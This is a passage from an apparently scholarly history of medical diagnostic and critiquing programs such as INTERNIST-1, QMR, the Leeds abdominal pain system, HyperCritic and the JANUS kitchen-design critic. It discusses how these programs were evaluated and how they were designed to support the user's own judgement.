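Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. Each report gives the findings, an invited physician's opinion, and then the pathologists' diagnosis. The program received only what the invited physician had known. The 19 cases included 43 major diagnoses.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
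|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnoses of diseases the patient did not have | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diseases, the clinicians 28 and the discussants 35. This is impressive for a method that mostly adds up points, especially as the journal's cases were hard. But the team had reviewed 42 cases and rejected 23 because at least one major diagnosis was missing from the knowledge base. Miller and colleagues thought this was fair, since the program could not name a disease it did not contain. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. In a hospital, nobody could exclude such cases in advance, because the diagnosis would still be unknown. A physician would therefore meet failures that the test left out, and would have no obvious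 way to recognize them.

The program's most common error, made six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case, the patient had low potassium and hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure. The program's profile of encephalopathy included low potassium because it can help bring on the condition. The program instead attributed the low potassium to the encephalopathy and stopped searching for the actual cause.

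The program also could not reason about anatomy. In another case, it could not distinguish whether the pressure on a patient's stomach came from the liver or the pancreas, and it diagnosed a liver tumor when the patient had pancreatitis.

The timing of symptoms was another difficulty. In appendicitis, pain typically begins around the navel and moves to the lower right within hours, and fever follows. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, might have had fever and pain at the lower right for a long time before any pain near the navel. Miller points out that the entries for these two patients would differ only in that one would include "abdomen pain acute" and the other "abdomen pain chronic".

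The program counted related findings twice. For example, people with too much of one form of bilirubin, a bile pigment, in their blood usually have it in their urine as well, and the program awarded points for both. This favored the most common explanation. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis when later evidence contradicted it. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

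### From a better oracle to a smaller job

Pople set out to fix these faults with a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent time, anatomy and severity. CADUCEUS needed much more detailed knowledge of each disease, and the medical literature had no standard way of describing how an illness develops. Myers told his colleagues that he had already spent ten years on the existing knowledge base and could not put in another person-century.

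Miller took a different direction because the program was slow and hard to use and access; its accuracy had little to do with the decision. A typical consultation took 60 to 90 minutes. The user first had to translate the patient's record into the program's own vocabulary, which had about 3,550 findings in 1982 and eventually 5,000. In a sample consultation from 1981, the user entered 50 findings that the patient had and 15 that she did not before the program asked its first question. Running a case also required an account on a computer at Stanford, and getting one depended on a federal grant.

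The builders also realized that, in Miller's words, "few clinicians lost all their diagnostic abilities" when a case was difficult. A physician with a hard case might want to know which diseases combine a heart murmur with an enlarged spleen, or whether a favored diagnosis fits. INTERNIST-1 could answer only by working through the entire case, including the parts the physician had already solved.

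Miller and Masarie (1990) made the general argument against the older approach in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*. They named it after the oracles of ancient Greece, to whom people brought questions and who answered with pronouncements. Under this model, the physician supplies the case and stands by while the program solves it. Miller and Masarie believed that developers in the 1970s had chosen too ambitious a model, and that this was one reason diagnostic programs had not won wide acceptance. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes their alternative as much more interactive and under the user's control.

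Miller and Masarie, who had spent years building such a program, held a position close to Woods's but for a different reason. Woods worried about what a consultation would do to the user's authority and skill, while Miller and Masarie argued mainly from how much the physician already knew. Miller considered the "intelligent clinician-user" the most important part of the diagnostic process.

The two-page article describes how its authors changed their minds about their own program. It does not establish that physicians rejected INTERNIST-1 because it behaved like an oracle. An hour of typing would put off most physicians whatever the program did afterward, and they might have liked an oracle that answered in two minutes. MYCIN covered a far narrower subject and could explain its reasoning, but according to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter in that project's history,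 nobody ever used it routinely in patient care either.

### What Quick Medical Reference did

The successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), grew out of Miller's monthly task of printing several hundred pages of the knowledge base for Myers to consult. When personal computers appeared, Miller wrote programs to display and sort the same material on screen, and then added ways of reasoning with it. QMR could answer most questions in seconds or a few minutes, and it offered help at three levels.

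At the simplest level, it was an electronic textbook. A physician could look up the most common findings in a rare disease, or ask which diseases resemble acute gout.

At the middle level, QMR combined a few pieces of knowledge. For example, a physician could enter fever, a particular heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count. QMR would then list 135 ranked possibilities, with subacute bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining, first. The list also included pairs of diseases that could together explain the findings. The physician chose which findings to ask about, and entered four instead of 65.

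The physician could also propose a diagnosis and have QMR criticize it. A physician who suggested alcoholic hepatitis for the invented patient above would get three lists: findings that the diagnosis explains, such as the jaundice; findings that are usual in the disease but absent here, such as loss of appetite; and suggestions for what to check next, perhaps a biopsy to look for Mallory bodies. INTERNIST-1 had compiled very similar lists for every disease it considered, but it used them to calculate scores and choose questions. QMR showed them to the physician, who could then dispute them, which is much closer to Woods's idea of giving people evidence to weigh. Other developers built whole programs around this kind of criticism.

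The third level was a full case analysis like INTERNIST-1's. QMR therefore kept the oracle, but as one tool among several.

Even with the new design, QMR was not easy to adopt. At meetings of the American College of Physicians, the team found that physicians expected functions QMR did not have and overlooked ones it did. Even very capable clinicians could not learn to use it productively from a one-hour lecture. They had to type in their own problems with an experienced user beside them. A company began selling QMR in the early 1990s, and Miller suspects that sales eventually faltered because buyers received too little training. It is no longer sold. One advantage of an oracle is that users only have to answer its questions, without needing to know which tool to pick.

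### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, surveyed physicians at the height of the enthusiasm for consultation programs. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and 61 were Stanford faculty or local physicians who had not. Those 61 came from a random sample of 149, most of whom never answered.

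The physicians rated possible features from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important).

| The program should ... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

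Respondents cared much more about explanations than about perfect accuracy. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even a very accurate one. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it. Almost half of the respondents had never used a computer, so many were rating features they could only imagine. They also thought such programs were quite unlikely to waste their time, but they might have changed their minds after using INTERNIST-1 for an hour.

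Teach and Shortliffe were inconsistent about how far their results would generalize. In a footnote, they warn against applying the results with certainty to physicians nationally, because almost everyone surveyed was an academic or had ties to Stanford. Yet they begin their recommendations by stating that there is no reason to expect a national survey to differ much. The footnote is more convincing, especially since physicians in private practice were less favorable than academics even within this group.

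A survey like this can show what would put people off trying a program, but not whether an explanation would help them diagnose patients correctly.

### Testing programs, and then physicians with programs

By the 1990s several diagnostic programs were on sale. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster et al., 1994) compared QMR with Dxplain, Iliad and Meditel. Ten expert clinicians wrote summaries of 105 difficult cases based on real patients. The experimenters entered each case in each program's vocabulary and compared the ranked list of diagnoses it produced with the experts' own list. No program did best on every measure.

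This test was much larger than the one in 1982, and independent experts supplied the cases. But it tested QMR by its ranked lists, the part of the program that most resembled an oracle. If a physician uses QMR to check one suspicion, the right answer's position in a list hardly matters. Like MYCIN's evaluation, the study left out the person who would use the program.

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) reported a study of 216 people at three American medical centers that had not helped develop the programs being tested. A third were faculty members, a third residents and a third final-year medical students. After training, each participant worked through nine difficult cases from a set of 36, first alone and then using either QMR or Iliad, and listed possible diagnoses both times. One person's data were lost,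 leaving 1,935 attempts. The table counts an attempt as correct if the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list. Some of its entries are calculated from the study's reported totals.

| | Correct after consultation | Incorrect after consultation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
| Incorrect before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

The share of lists containing the correct diagnosis rose from 39.5% to 45.4% after participants used the programs. The gain was modest because participants added the right diagnosis in about a fifth of the cases they had missed but dropped it in 15% of the cases they had got right, losing one correct diagnosis for every two they gained. A test of the programs alone could not have detected the 117 losses, because each loss required a person who had already thought of the right diagnosis.

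Friedman and colleagues had no control group that reviewed the cases a second time without a program, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look itself. But both groups looked twice, so this would not easily explain why the improvement was more than twice as large with QMR as with Iliad (0.45 against 0.20 standard deviations on a score for the quality of the list). The programs probably contributed something. Students improved more than residents and faculty members, which fits Miller's view that experienced clinicians need less help.

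In Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs (1999), *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance*, 108 physicians, mostly internists and family physicians, used QMR on written cases. The experimenters had sorted the cases by difficulty and by how good QMR's information on them could be. The physicians did better on the easier cases and on those for which QMR could offer better information. A physician with a real patient would not know in advance how difficult the case was or how good QMR's information on it could be.

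Miller calls studies of this type "in vitro" because they use artificial cases or settings, and argues that a mature program also needs tests during real care. Only such tests can show whether busy clinicians find the advice worth their time. The best evidence by that standard for any diagnostic program of the period came from a project in Leeds, England, which had started with something very like an oracle.

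### The Leeds abdominal pain program

The surgeon F. T. de Dombal led the work at Leeds. His program covered only severe abdominal pain that had begun recently, and it chose among a short list of causes. Surgeons treating such pain must decide urgently whether to operate, because an inflamed appendix can burst if they wait too long, but they may operate unnecessarily if they rush.

The program used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients with this kind of pain have appendicitis, and the pain has moved to the lower right in 60% of them and in 10% of the others. Then 15 patients with appendicitis and 7.5 without it have pain that has moved, so the probability of appendicitis in such a patient is 15/22.5, or 67%. The real program combined many findings, and its percentages came from patient records instead of an expert's judgment.

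*Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reports the first trial, which compared the program with the doctors on a Leeds surgical unit. Over 304 patients, the program was right in 91.8% of cases and the most senior doctor to see each patient in 79.6%. Like MYCIN's evaluation, this was a contest between person and machine, but it took place as real patients arrived.

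*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later, much larger trial of the program in eight hospitals across England. The trial involved more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients, 4,075 of them in a baseline period before the program was installed. Doctors recorded their findings on a standard form, and the computer compared each patient with 6,000 earlier patients from 13 countries.

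| Measure | Baseline | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis was correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Surgical team's diagnosis was correct after investigation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| Inflamed appendix had burst before surgery | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Bad management errors, such as delaying necessary surgery for 24 hours | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Patients who died | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34), but the other differences were statistically significant. Operations that found nothing needing surgery also fell, from 313 a year to 174. This is important because a surgeon can always prevent burst appendices by operating on more people. Both kinds of mistake became less common, so the doctors had become better at telling which patients needed surgery, not just quicker to operate.

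These results are much more impressive than anything reported for QMR, and they concern what happened to patients. They are a serious objection to any claim that a program that computes an answer cannot help physicians. Several differences from INTERNIST-1 probably matter. The program dealt with one common complaint, so its form could be short. Its users were junior doctors who were right less than half the time on their own, whereas Miller assumed a clinician who could solve most of the case. The trial also measured the doctors' diagnoses and decisions, and the program's opinion was one thing they could consider.

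### Was it the program or the form?

The trial introduced several changes at once, as had an earlier study in the emergency department at Leeds. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) had doctors diagnose 1,196 patients using a structured case sheet, ran the cases through the program afterward, and regularly told the doctors how they and the computer had performed. The doctors became more accurate, but any of these changes could have been responsible.

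Adams and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the forms, the computer and performance reports by dividing 112 doctors in four of their eight hospitals into groups. Before the trial, the first doctor's diagnosis was correct in 45.7% of cases. This rose to 56.7% with the forms alone and 64.8% with forms and a computer. Doctors who also received reports on their performance averaged at least 68% in every hospital. On these figures, the forms added 11 percentage points and the computer another eight. A statistical analysis also found that forms and computers contributed about equally.

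A form can improve a diagnosis without any calculation. A tired junior doctor is less likely to forget to ask whether the pain has moved if the form has a box for the answer. The form may also make doctors commit to a diagnosis. In the trial, a missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of patients for whom the first doctor recorded no diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%. Adams and colleagues accept that this fall explains part of the improvement, although firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common.

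Sutton (1989) was much harsher about this line of research in the review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*. He found poor trial design, bias, selective reporting and unjustified conclusions, and considered the computer less accurate than clinicians. He agreed that patients did better after hospitals introduced computer-aided diagnosis, but he attributed much of the benefit to structured data collection and some to feedback, and thought future work should concentrate on those.

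Sutton is right that the form accounted for much of the benefit. Whether the computer was less accurate than clinicians depends on which clinicians he meant. In the multicentre trial, its most probable diagnosis was correct in 68.2% of the cases that doctors ran through it and whose outcome was known, compared with 65.3% for the first doctor and 74.2% for the surgical team after investigation. The comparison is rough because doctors often skipped the computer when a case was obvious, and including those cases would have raised its accuracy to over 70%. The 68.2% was also far below the 91.8% the program achieved in its home unit in 1972, so the earlier score was a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

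His dismissal of the computer fits less well with the eight additional points. They are not conclusive, because Adams and colleagues do not describe assigning doctors to groups at random, and keener doctors may have ended up with the computers. But a program no more accurate than its user can still help if the two make different mistakes. Doctors may also examine a patient more carefully when they know a computer will process their findings. Adams and colleagues leaned toward something like this second explanation, writing that it would be "facile" to credit the computer's feedback with the entire improvement and that the whole package had encouraged inexperienced doctors to do the work properly.

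At Leeds, filling in the program's form seems to have made doctors better at diagnosis, which complicates Woods's criticism of the data-gatherer role. But these doctors had to diagnose and treat the patients they examined, and the form covered facts they needed for their own decisions. A technician who answers questions one at a time without knowing the reason for each has much less chance to learn from the answers.

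Even this program was a burden on its users. Where the trial encouraged use of the computer, doctors ran it themselves for 44.5% of patients, and a research assistant ran it for another 29.6%. Of the 76 users who answered a survey afterward, nearly all wanted the system to be more widely available, but 30% found it time-consuming when they were busy. According to Sutton, hospitals made little use of it by 1989. Miller (1994) described it as "common wisdom" that diagnostic programs would do best where hospital computers already held the patient's data, so physicians would not have to type it all in.

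## Critiquing systems in medicine

A critiquing system takes in a case and the user's whole plan for it, then comments on any problems it finds in the plan. QMR could do the same for a proposed diagnosis.

A critiquing system comments on a plan the physician has already made, so the physician stays in control and has to think the case through first. This may avoid a problem Layton and colleagues saw in pilots, who examined a route less critically when the computer had suggested it first. But committing to a plan could also make a physician defend a bad one. Only a controlled experiment, such as the later one in blood banks, can show whether people make fewer errors with a critiquing system.

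### Two ways to criticize a plan

*Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defense research agency, distinguishes two kinds of critic. A differential critic works out its own solution, compares it with the user's and comments on the differences. An analytical critic checks the user's solution for known kinds of error without working out its own.

As an invented example, suppose a patient with a chest infection is allergic to penicillin. The differential critic's own choice would be the antibiotic doxycycline. The analytical critic has only one rule, that patients with this allergy should not receive penicillins.

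| Physician's plan | Differential critic | Analytical critic |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | Recommends doxycycline instead | Warns about the allergy |
| Another antibiotic that would work equally well | Recommends doxycycline instead | No comment |
| Doxycycline at ten times the usual dose | Recommends the usual dose | No comment |

The second row shows the main weakness of differential critics. They can criticize a good plan because it differs from the one they generated. Irandoust adds that if the two solutions are fundamentally different, such a critic can report that its own is good but cannot explain what is wrong with the user's. The third row shows the corresponding weakness of analytical critics. The program makes no comment because it has no rule about doses, but the physician may take this as approval.

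Analytical critics need much less knowledge than differential critics, which need all the knowledge a consultation program needs and are brittle in the same way. If a differential critic's own answer is wrong, it will criticize a physician who is right. An analytical critic such as a spelling checker can find mistakes in a sentence it could not have written.

### ATTENDING and the discussion of risk

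Perry Miller, an anesthesiologist at Yale University (not the Randolph Miller who worked on INTERNIST-1), presented ATTENDING, his program for critiquing anesthesia plans, to his colleagues in *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* (1983). In *Medical Plan-Analysis* (1983), he objected that other programs in effect tried to tell physicians how to practice medicine. He wanted a program to identify a plan's risks, assess them and discuss how reducing one might increase another.

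According to Irandoust, ATTENDING was a differential critic. It first arranged the physician's plan as a hierarchy of goals and subgoals, then worked down from the top, evaluating each part by using its own ability to generate solutions.

A man with kidney failure, whose blood potassium is already high, needs an emergency operation for a blocked bowel. The anesthesiologist enters these facts and a plan for general anesthesia with three drugs: thiopental to put the man to sleep, succinylcholine to relax his muscles so that a breathing tube can go in, and halothane to keep him asleep.

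The program starts with the choice of general anesthesia and finds no reason to object. It then examines the three steps below it. At the second step, two risks conflict:

- The man's stomach may be full, so he could inhale vomit before the tube is in place. Succinylcholine acts within about a minute, which keeps this dangerous period short.
- Succinylcholine also releases potassium from the muscles, and a further rise could stop his heart. A slower relaxant would avoid this but would leave his airway unprotected for longer.

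The anesthesiologist might therefore read in the comment that most of the plan is acceptable and that succinylcholine is a sensible precaution against inhaling vomit, but that the patient's potassium level makes the drug dangerous. The comment would then offer a slower relaxant as an option, along with its disadvantage. The anesthesiologist may know something that settles the question, for example that a nurse has already emptied the man's stomach through a tube.

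Like QMR's lists, such a comment gives the physician evidence to weigh instead of an answer to accept or reject. It also suits a field where good physicians often make different choices.

The paper *ATTENDING* suggests that this approach may be more acceptable to physicians and may avoid some social, medical and legal drawbacks of telling them what to do. The legal benefit is doubtful. If the anesthesiologist ignores the comment and the patient's heart stops, the hospital will have a record of the warning. This is a milder form of Woods's double bind, because a comment that sets out both risks at least shows that there could be good reasons to use the drug.

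### ONCOCIN and differences that matter

The builders of ONCOCIN, Stanford's cancer treatment adviser, wanted busy oncologists to use it themselves. The program followed protocols, detailed treatment plans that specify the drugs, the doses and when to change them. At first, ONCOCIN recommended a treatment and the physician could override it.

Physicians using ONCOCIN were annoyed by repeatedly having to override recommendations that differed only slightly from what they intended. Langlotz and Shortliffe therefore had the physician enter a plan first, which ONCOCIN then compared with its own plan.

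A differential critic that reported every discrepancy would be just as annoying. An oncologist who rounds a dose of 98 milligrams to 100 does not need the difference explained. Irandoust describes the usual solution of reporting only differences beyond a set threshold.

Some differences between the plans also follow from others. Suppose ONCOCIN would postpone treatment for a week because the patient's white cell count is low, while the physician plans to give three drugs today. All three doses differ from the program's, but the only disagreement worth explaining is whether to treat today. Langlotz and Shortliffe's program therefore compared the most general decisions first. If both plans give the same drugs today, the program can go on to compare the doses, where a large difference would be worth explaining.

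With a protocol, the program also did not have to work out what the physician was trying to achieve. Johan van der Lei (1991) points out in *Critiquing Based on Computer-Stored Medical Records* that a critic of this kind assumes the physician intends to follow the protocol. It can therefore criticize only departures from the protocol, including those the physician made knowingly, as when an oncologist delays treatment so that a patient can attend a wedding.

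### HyperCritic and the existing record

Someone still had to enter the case and the plan into critiquing systems of this kind. Physicians could dial in to the American Medical Association's computer network to submit their cases to HT-Advisor, a program for high blood pressure by Perry Miller and colleagues. A physician who already has a plan may have little reason to do so.

Van der Lei, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, and Mark Musen developed HyperCritic, a program that commented on how Dutch general practitioners (GPs) treated high blood pressure. It read the records that GPs already kept on a system called ELIAS. These contained both the patient's condition and the GP's actions, so HyperCritic asked the GPs no questions. More than 200 practices had ELIAS, and most of its users no longer kept paper records.

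HyperCritic first compared the prescriptions from one visit with those from earlier visits to find out what the GP had done, such as starting a drug or increasing a dose. It then ran four kinds of check on each action:

- Preparation checks looked for steps that should have come first, such as a kidney test before certain drugs.
- Selection checks looked for reasons why the action might be unsuitable, such as another illness or an excessive dose.
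- Monitoring checks looked for missing follow-up tests.
- Responding checks looked for developments that called for action, such as a side effect.

HyperCritic was an analytical critic by Irandoust's definitions because it never worked out a treatment of its own. Its checks applied to any drug, and it stored facts about particular drugs separately. If researchers found that a drug did not cause a certain side effect, someone could delete that fact in one place. In CARE, an earlier program of reminders for physicians, the same fact could be embedded in four different rules.

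Van der Lei gives the example of a 47-year-old man whose GP started him on 25 milligrams a day of captopril, a drug that lowers blood pressure. HyperCritic commented that the record contained no cholesterol test. Two months later the man had a cough. The GP raised the captopril to 75 milligrams and prescribed noscapine, a cough suppressant. HyperCritic then commented that the next dose should have been 50 milligrams, that the GP should have checked the man's kidneys about four weeks after starting the drug, and that captopril can cause a cough. It recommended stopping captopril if the GP believed the drug was responsible.

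The GP had written that members of the man's family had a similar cough, which suggests a virus. HyperCritic could not use this note because it was free text rather than coded data. Even if the note had been coded, the program had no way to judge whether it made the comment irrelevant. Van der Lei uses the case to illustrate the program's limits, but the comment seems more useful than he allows, because the man was about to take a second drug for a cough that the first might have caused. If the GP had already considered this, he or she would have lost only a few seconds reading the comment.

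### HyperCritic and eight physicians

To test HyperCritic, van der Lei and colleagues randomly selected 20 patients with high blood pressure from two practices. Their records covered 243 visits. Two hospital specialists and six GPs read the records and wrote comments on the treatment, without being able to question the GPs who had given it. Each of the eight then judged whether each comment on the combined list was correct. They also judged 31 comments that only HyperCritic had made, without knowing that these came from a computer.

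| Physicians who judged the comment correct | All comments | Made by HyperCritic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 260 | 118 (45%) |
| 4 or 5 | 115 | 41 (36%) |
| 3 or fewer | 93 | 10 (11%) |
| Total | 468 | 169 (36%) |

Seventy percent of HyperCritic's comments had the support of at least six of the eight physicians, and only 6% had the support of three or fewer. But the program missed more than half of the comments that had strong support. Many of the missed comments were about diagnosis, which the designers had mostly left out of the program's task.

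Twenty of the 118 well-supported comments were ones that none of the eight physician reviewers had made. For example, a GP changed a patient's drugs in August and next saw him in January, and HyperCritic commented that the GP should have measured the effect within six weeks. All eight reviewers agreed with this comment when they read it, so they had apparently known the principle but overlooked the gap. This is good evidence for what a critiquing system can add, because a program can consistently check every interval in every record.

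Van der Lei also ranked HyperCritic against the individual physicians and concluded that it could compete with them within its limited field. He removed the comments that were outside the program's task or depended on free text, which left 298. He then took the majority view of all nine reviewers, including HyperCritic, as correct. Each reviewer's score, the "index of merit", was the share of correct comments accepted plus the share of incorrect comments rejected, minus 1. HyperCritic scored 0.62, and the physicians scored from 0.30 to 0.56.

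This ranking overstates the program's performance. It leaves out 170 comments, mostly ones that the program could not have made. The physicians also had to vote on each comment, whereas the study treated HyperCritic as rejecting any comment it had not made. The program therefore got credit for rejecting incorrect comments that its rules did not cover. The lowest-scoring physician accepted 94% of the comments that the majority thought correct, but also 64% of those it thought incorrect. He may simply have been quick to agree with criticism.

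The treating GPs did not receive the comments during the study, so the study cannot show whether HyperCritic would have improved their patients' care.

### What the record leaves out

Even a human critic who has only the patient's record can misjudge the treating doctor's plan. In an earlier study, van der Lei and colleagues gave a specialist the computer records of five patients with high blood pressure, and he made 48 comments. The GP who had treated the patients considered 25 relevant, 11 partly relevant and 12 irrelevant. The GP's most common reason for not fully accepting a comment, given ten times, was that the specialist had misunderstood his intentions or reasoning.

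For example, the specialist thought some of the tests were unnecessary. The patient had asked for them because a relative with high blood pressure had recently died of a rare disease, and she was afraid she had it too. The specialist also objected that the first dose of a drug was too low, but the GP had prescribed it for a different problem. Three other GPs who reviewed the comments failed to notice such misunderstandings, so the hospital specialist's unfamiliarity with general practice was not the only cause.

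Van der Lei explains that a medical record mostly states what the physician did and seldom explains why. HyperCritic's designers therefore restricted its comments so that it never criticized a test as unnecessary just because the record gave no reason for it. This prevented many misguided comments, but it also meant the program could not help reduce wasteful testing.

Van der Lei wanted future systems to record physicians' reasoning in a coded form. This would help a critiquing system, but physicians would have to do the extra data entry that HyperCritic had been designed to avoid.

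A critic also cannot comment until there is a plan. HyperCritic commented only after a GP had recorded a diagnosis of high blood pressure. If a GP never noticed that a patient's readings were high, it would make no comment, although this patient might need help most. It also accepted the recorded diagnosis. One patient in the test had recently had a severe blow to the head, which can raise blood pressure for a time. HyperCritic checked for the standard tests but had no model of the possible causes, so it missed the head injury as a possible cause.

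### Too many comments

HyperCritic made about seven comments for every ten visits, and it covered only one condition. If a patient had five conditions, and a separate system commented on each at the same rate, the physician would receive three or four comments per visit. Van der Lei warned that too many irrelevant, unsolicited comments could antagonize physicians and make the important ones less effective. He therefore thought it more important for HyperCritic's comments to be right than for it to catch every problem.

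Designers can also choose subjects on which physicians are likely to welcome comments. In the study of five patients, van der Lei counted a comment as accepted if at least two of the three reviewing GPs considered it relevant and the third considered it at least partly relevant. The numbers are small, but by this standard the GPs accepted 12 of the 17 comments about carrying out a treatment, such as doses and side effects, compared with only 3 of the 18 about diagnosis and 3 of the 13 about the choice of treatment.

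Drug safety alerts in prescribing software are a simple form of analytical critic. In their 2006 review *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

A high override rate suggests wasted time, but it does not prove that physicians are ignoring good advice. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts should change the prescription. One physician accepts exactly those ten, and another accepts ten at random. Both override 90% of the alerts, but the first avoids all ten errors and the second avoids one on average. To tell them apart, someone has to review the overridden alerts and judge which were right.

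Van der Lei reports that Clement McDonald, who developed CARE, found that computer reviews had a significant effect on care only when physicians had agreed beforehand on the best approach. Van der Lei concludes that without accepted guidelines, a critic's comments are just another personal opinion.

This conflicts with one of the original arguments for critiquing, that physicians often disagree about treatment, so a program should discuss their plans instead of imposing its own. Both positions can be right about different kinds of comment. A reminder to test a patient's potassium is useful mainly to a physician who already believes in the test. A discussion of the risks of succinylcholine can help an anesthesiologist who ends up disagreeing with it, but it takes longer to read, and a busy GP may not want one he didn't request.

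## Critiquing systems in design work

Designing a kitchen differs from finding the fault in a broken pump because no single layout is correct. In the late 1980s, Gerhard Fischer's group at the University of Colorado built JANUS, a program that comments on kitchen floor plans while people draw them.

In *Embedding Critics in Design Environments*, Fischer, Nakakoji and colleagues argue that expert systems are a poor fit for design work. An expert system needs a complete statement of the problem at the start, but designers often discover what they want only by trying something. A couple may ask for a large table, for example, and give it up when they see the first drawing. The relevant knowledge also changes, as it did for designers of computer screens when graphics replaced plain text. No one person has all of this knowledge, since the designer may know the building code while the homeowner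 knows that the main cook is left-handed.

A laboratory can often identify the infection causing a patient's meningitis, but no comparable test can settle a disagreement about where to put a stove in a kitchen. Medicine still differs from design only in degree, since MYCIN's evaluators often disagreed about prescriptions too.

The Colorado group's kitchen critics had 24 rules, enough to comment on a kitchen design but too few to produce one. Each rule worked independently, so someone could add or change one without affecting the others.

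### One kitchen in JANUS

The JANUS screen has a palette of appliances, a work area for the floor plan, a catalog of finished kitchens and a space for messages. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1996) give examples of its rules in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, a chapter first published in 1991. The window area should be at least 10% of the floor area, a stove should be at least 12 inches from a door, and the distances between sink, stove and refrigerator should total less than 23 feet. JANUS tests the relevant rules whenever the designer changes the plan. It is an analytical critic because it does not work out a layout of its own.

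In this invented layout, a sink and a stove share a wall that ends at a door, and the sink has to stay in front of the window. Suppose the sink rule requires 18 inches of counter between the sink and the stove.

| Designer's action | Sink to stove | Stove to door | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places a 30-inch stove | – | 12 inches | None |
| Places the sink in front of the window | 12 inches | 12 inches | The sink is too near the stove |
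| Slides the stove toward the door | 18 inches | 6 inches | The stove is not away from the door |
| Swaps it for a 24-inch stove | 18 inches | 12 inches | None |

JANUS flagged a rule violation in the design. The designer's first repair broke another rule, which JANUS also flagged. The designer then thought of using a different stove, which satisfied both rules.

The designer could also have clicked on the first message to see the arguments behind it. *JANUS* (Fischer, McCall and Morch, 1990) reproduces a screen from the program that supplied this part of the system. The screen lists three considerations. Cooks often wash food in the sink and then take it to the stove, so the two should be close. The sink needs at least 24 inches of counter on one side and 18 on the other, to leave room for putting things down. In a small kitchen, however, the sink may have to go right next to the stove.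 After reading this, a designer with a small kitchen could reasonably keep the layout in the second row.

The group added these arguments because of a problem with an earlier program, CRACK, whose critics gave only brief explanations. CRACK's rules were rules of thumb that users were free to ignore, but Fischer and colleagues found that users had difficulty judging when to do so.

A library of arguments was not enough by itself either. In 1985, two classes of about 20 students each designed a shopping center and recorded their reasons in a structured form. This worked well until they began to draw the buildings, when it became practically impossible to get them to record anything. In JANUS, the critic's message takes the designer from the drawing directly to the relevant arguments, so the designer doesn't have to stop and search for them.

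### When to interrupt

An active critic comments as soon as it detects a problem, whereas a passive critic waits until the user asks for a critique. Fischer and colleagues describe two studies of this choice with FRAMER, a program for designing the windows and menus of other software. When the critics were passive, people often ran them only when they thought they had finished, and by then repairs took a lot of work. In the later study, active critics were more effective because they caught problems early. Fischer and colleagues give no figures for either study, and both studies examined the timing of criticism, not whether people needed it.

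Active critics have a drawback too, since the group's work with professional designers showed that a message at the wrong moment could break their concentration. For example, a designer deciding where to put the refrigerator has little use for advice that a double-bowl sink is better than a single one. JANUS had active critics but also a "Critique All" command, which ran every rule on request.

A program can also act before the designer makes a mistake. Robbins (1998), in *Design Critiquing Systems*, a survey from the University of California, Irvine, describes the "influencers" proposed by Barry Silverman. Such a program might color part of the plan red to show that an appliance cannot go there. This avoids interrupting the designer and having to repair the plan, but it suits firm prohibitions better than rules of thumb, because a designer may never consider a red area even when there is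 a good reason to use it.

### Objecting, suggesting and giving way

JANUS's messages mostly describe a problem and leave the remedy to the designer. For help, the designer can ask for a kitchen from the catalog that satisfies the rule. A "praise all" command lists the rules a plan already meets, so a beginner can learn from good kitchens as well as bad ones.

People can rely too much on a critiquing system even though it leaves the decision to them. In evaluations of FRAMER, many users did not understand why the program had made a suggestion, and they tended to follow it whether or not it suited their situation. The pilots who accepted the computer's route between two storms behaved similarly, although the FRAMER users had made their own design first.

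Designers who disagreed with a JANUS rule could change it. For example, they could replace "away from" with "near" in the rule about stoves and doors, and the objection would not appear again. Fischer and colleagues intended this for preferences such as the 23-foot limit, and thought users should leave building codes alone. But their own example of an edit is the stove rule, which they class as a safety standard elsewhere in the same chapter. A designer who removes it for one childless couple could forget to restore it for the next family.

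Changing the system was also hard. Andreas Girgensohn, a member of the group, tested an extended version that gave people a great deal of help with this, but according to Fischer and colleagues, none of his participants completed the changes without the supervisor stepping in.

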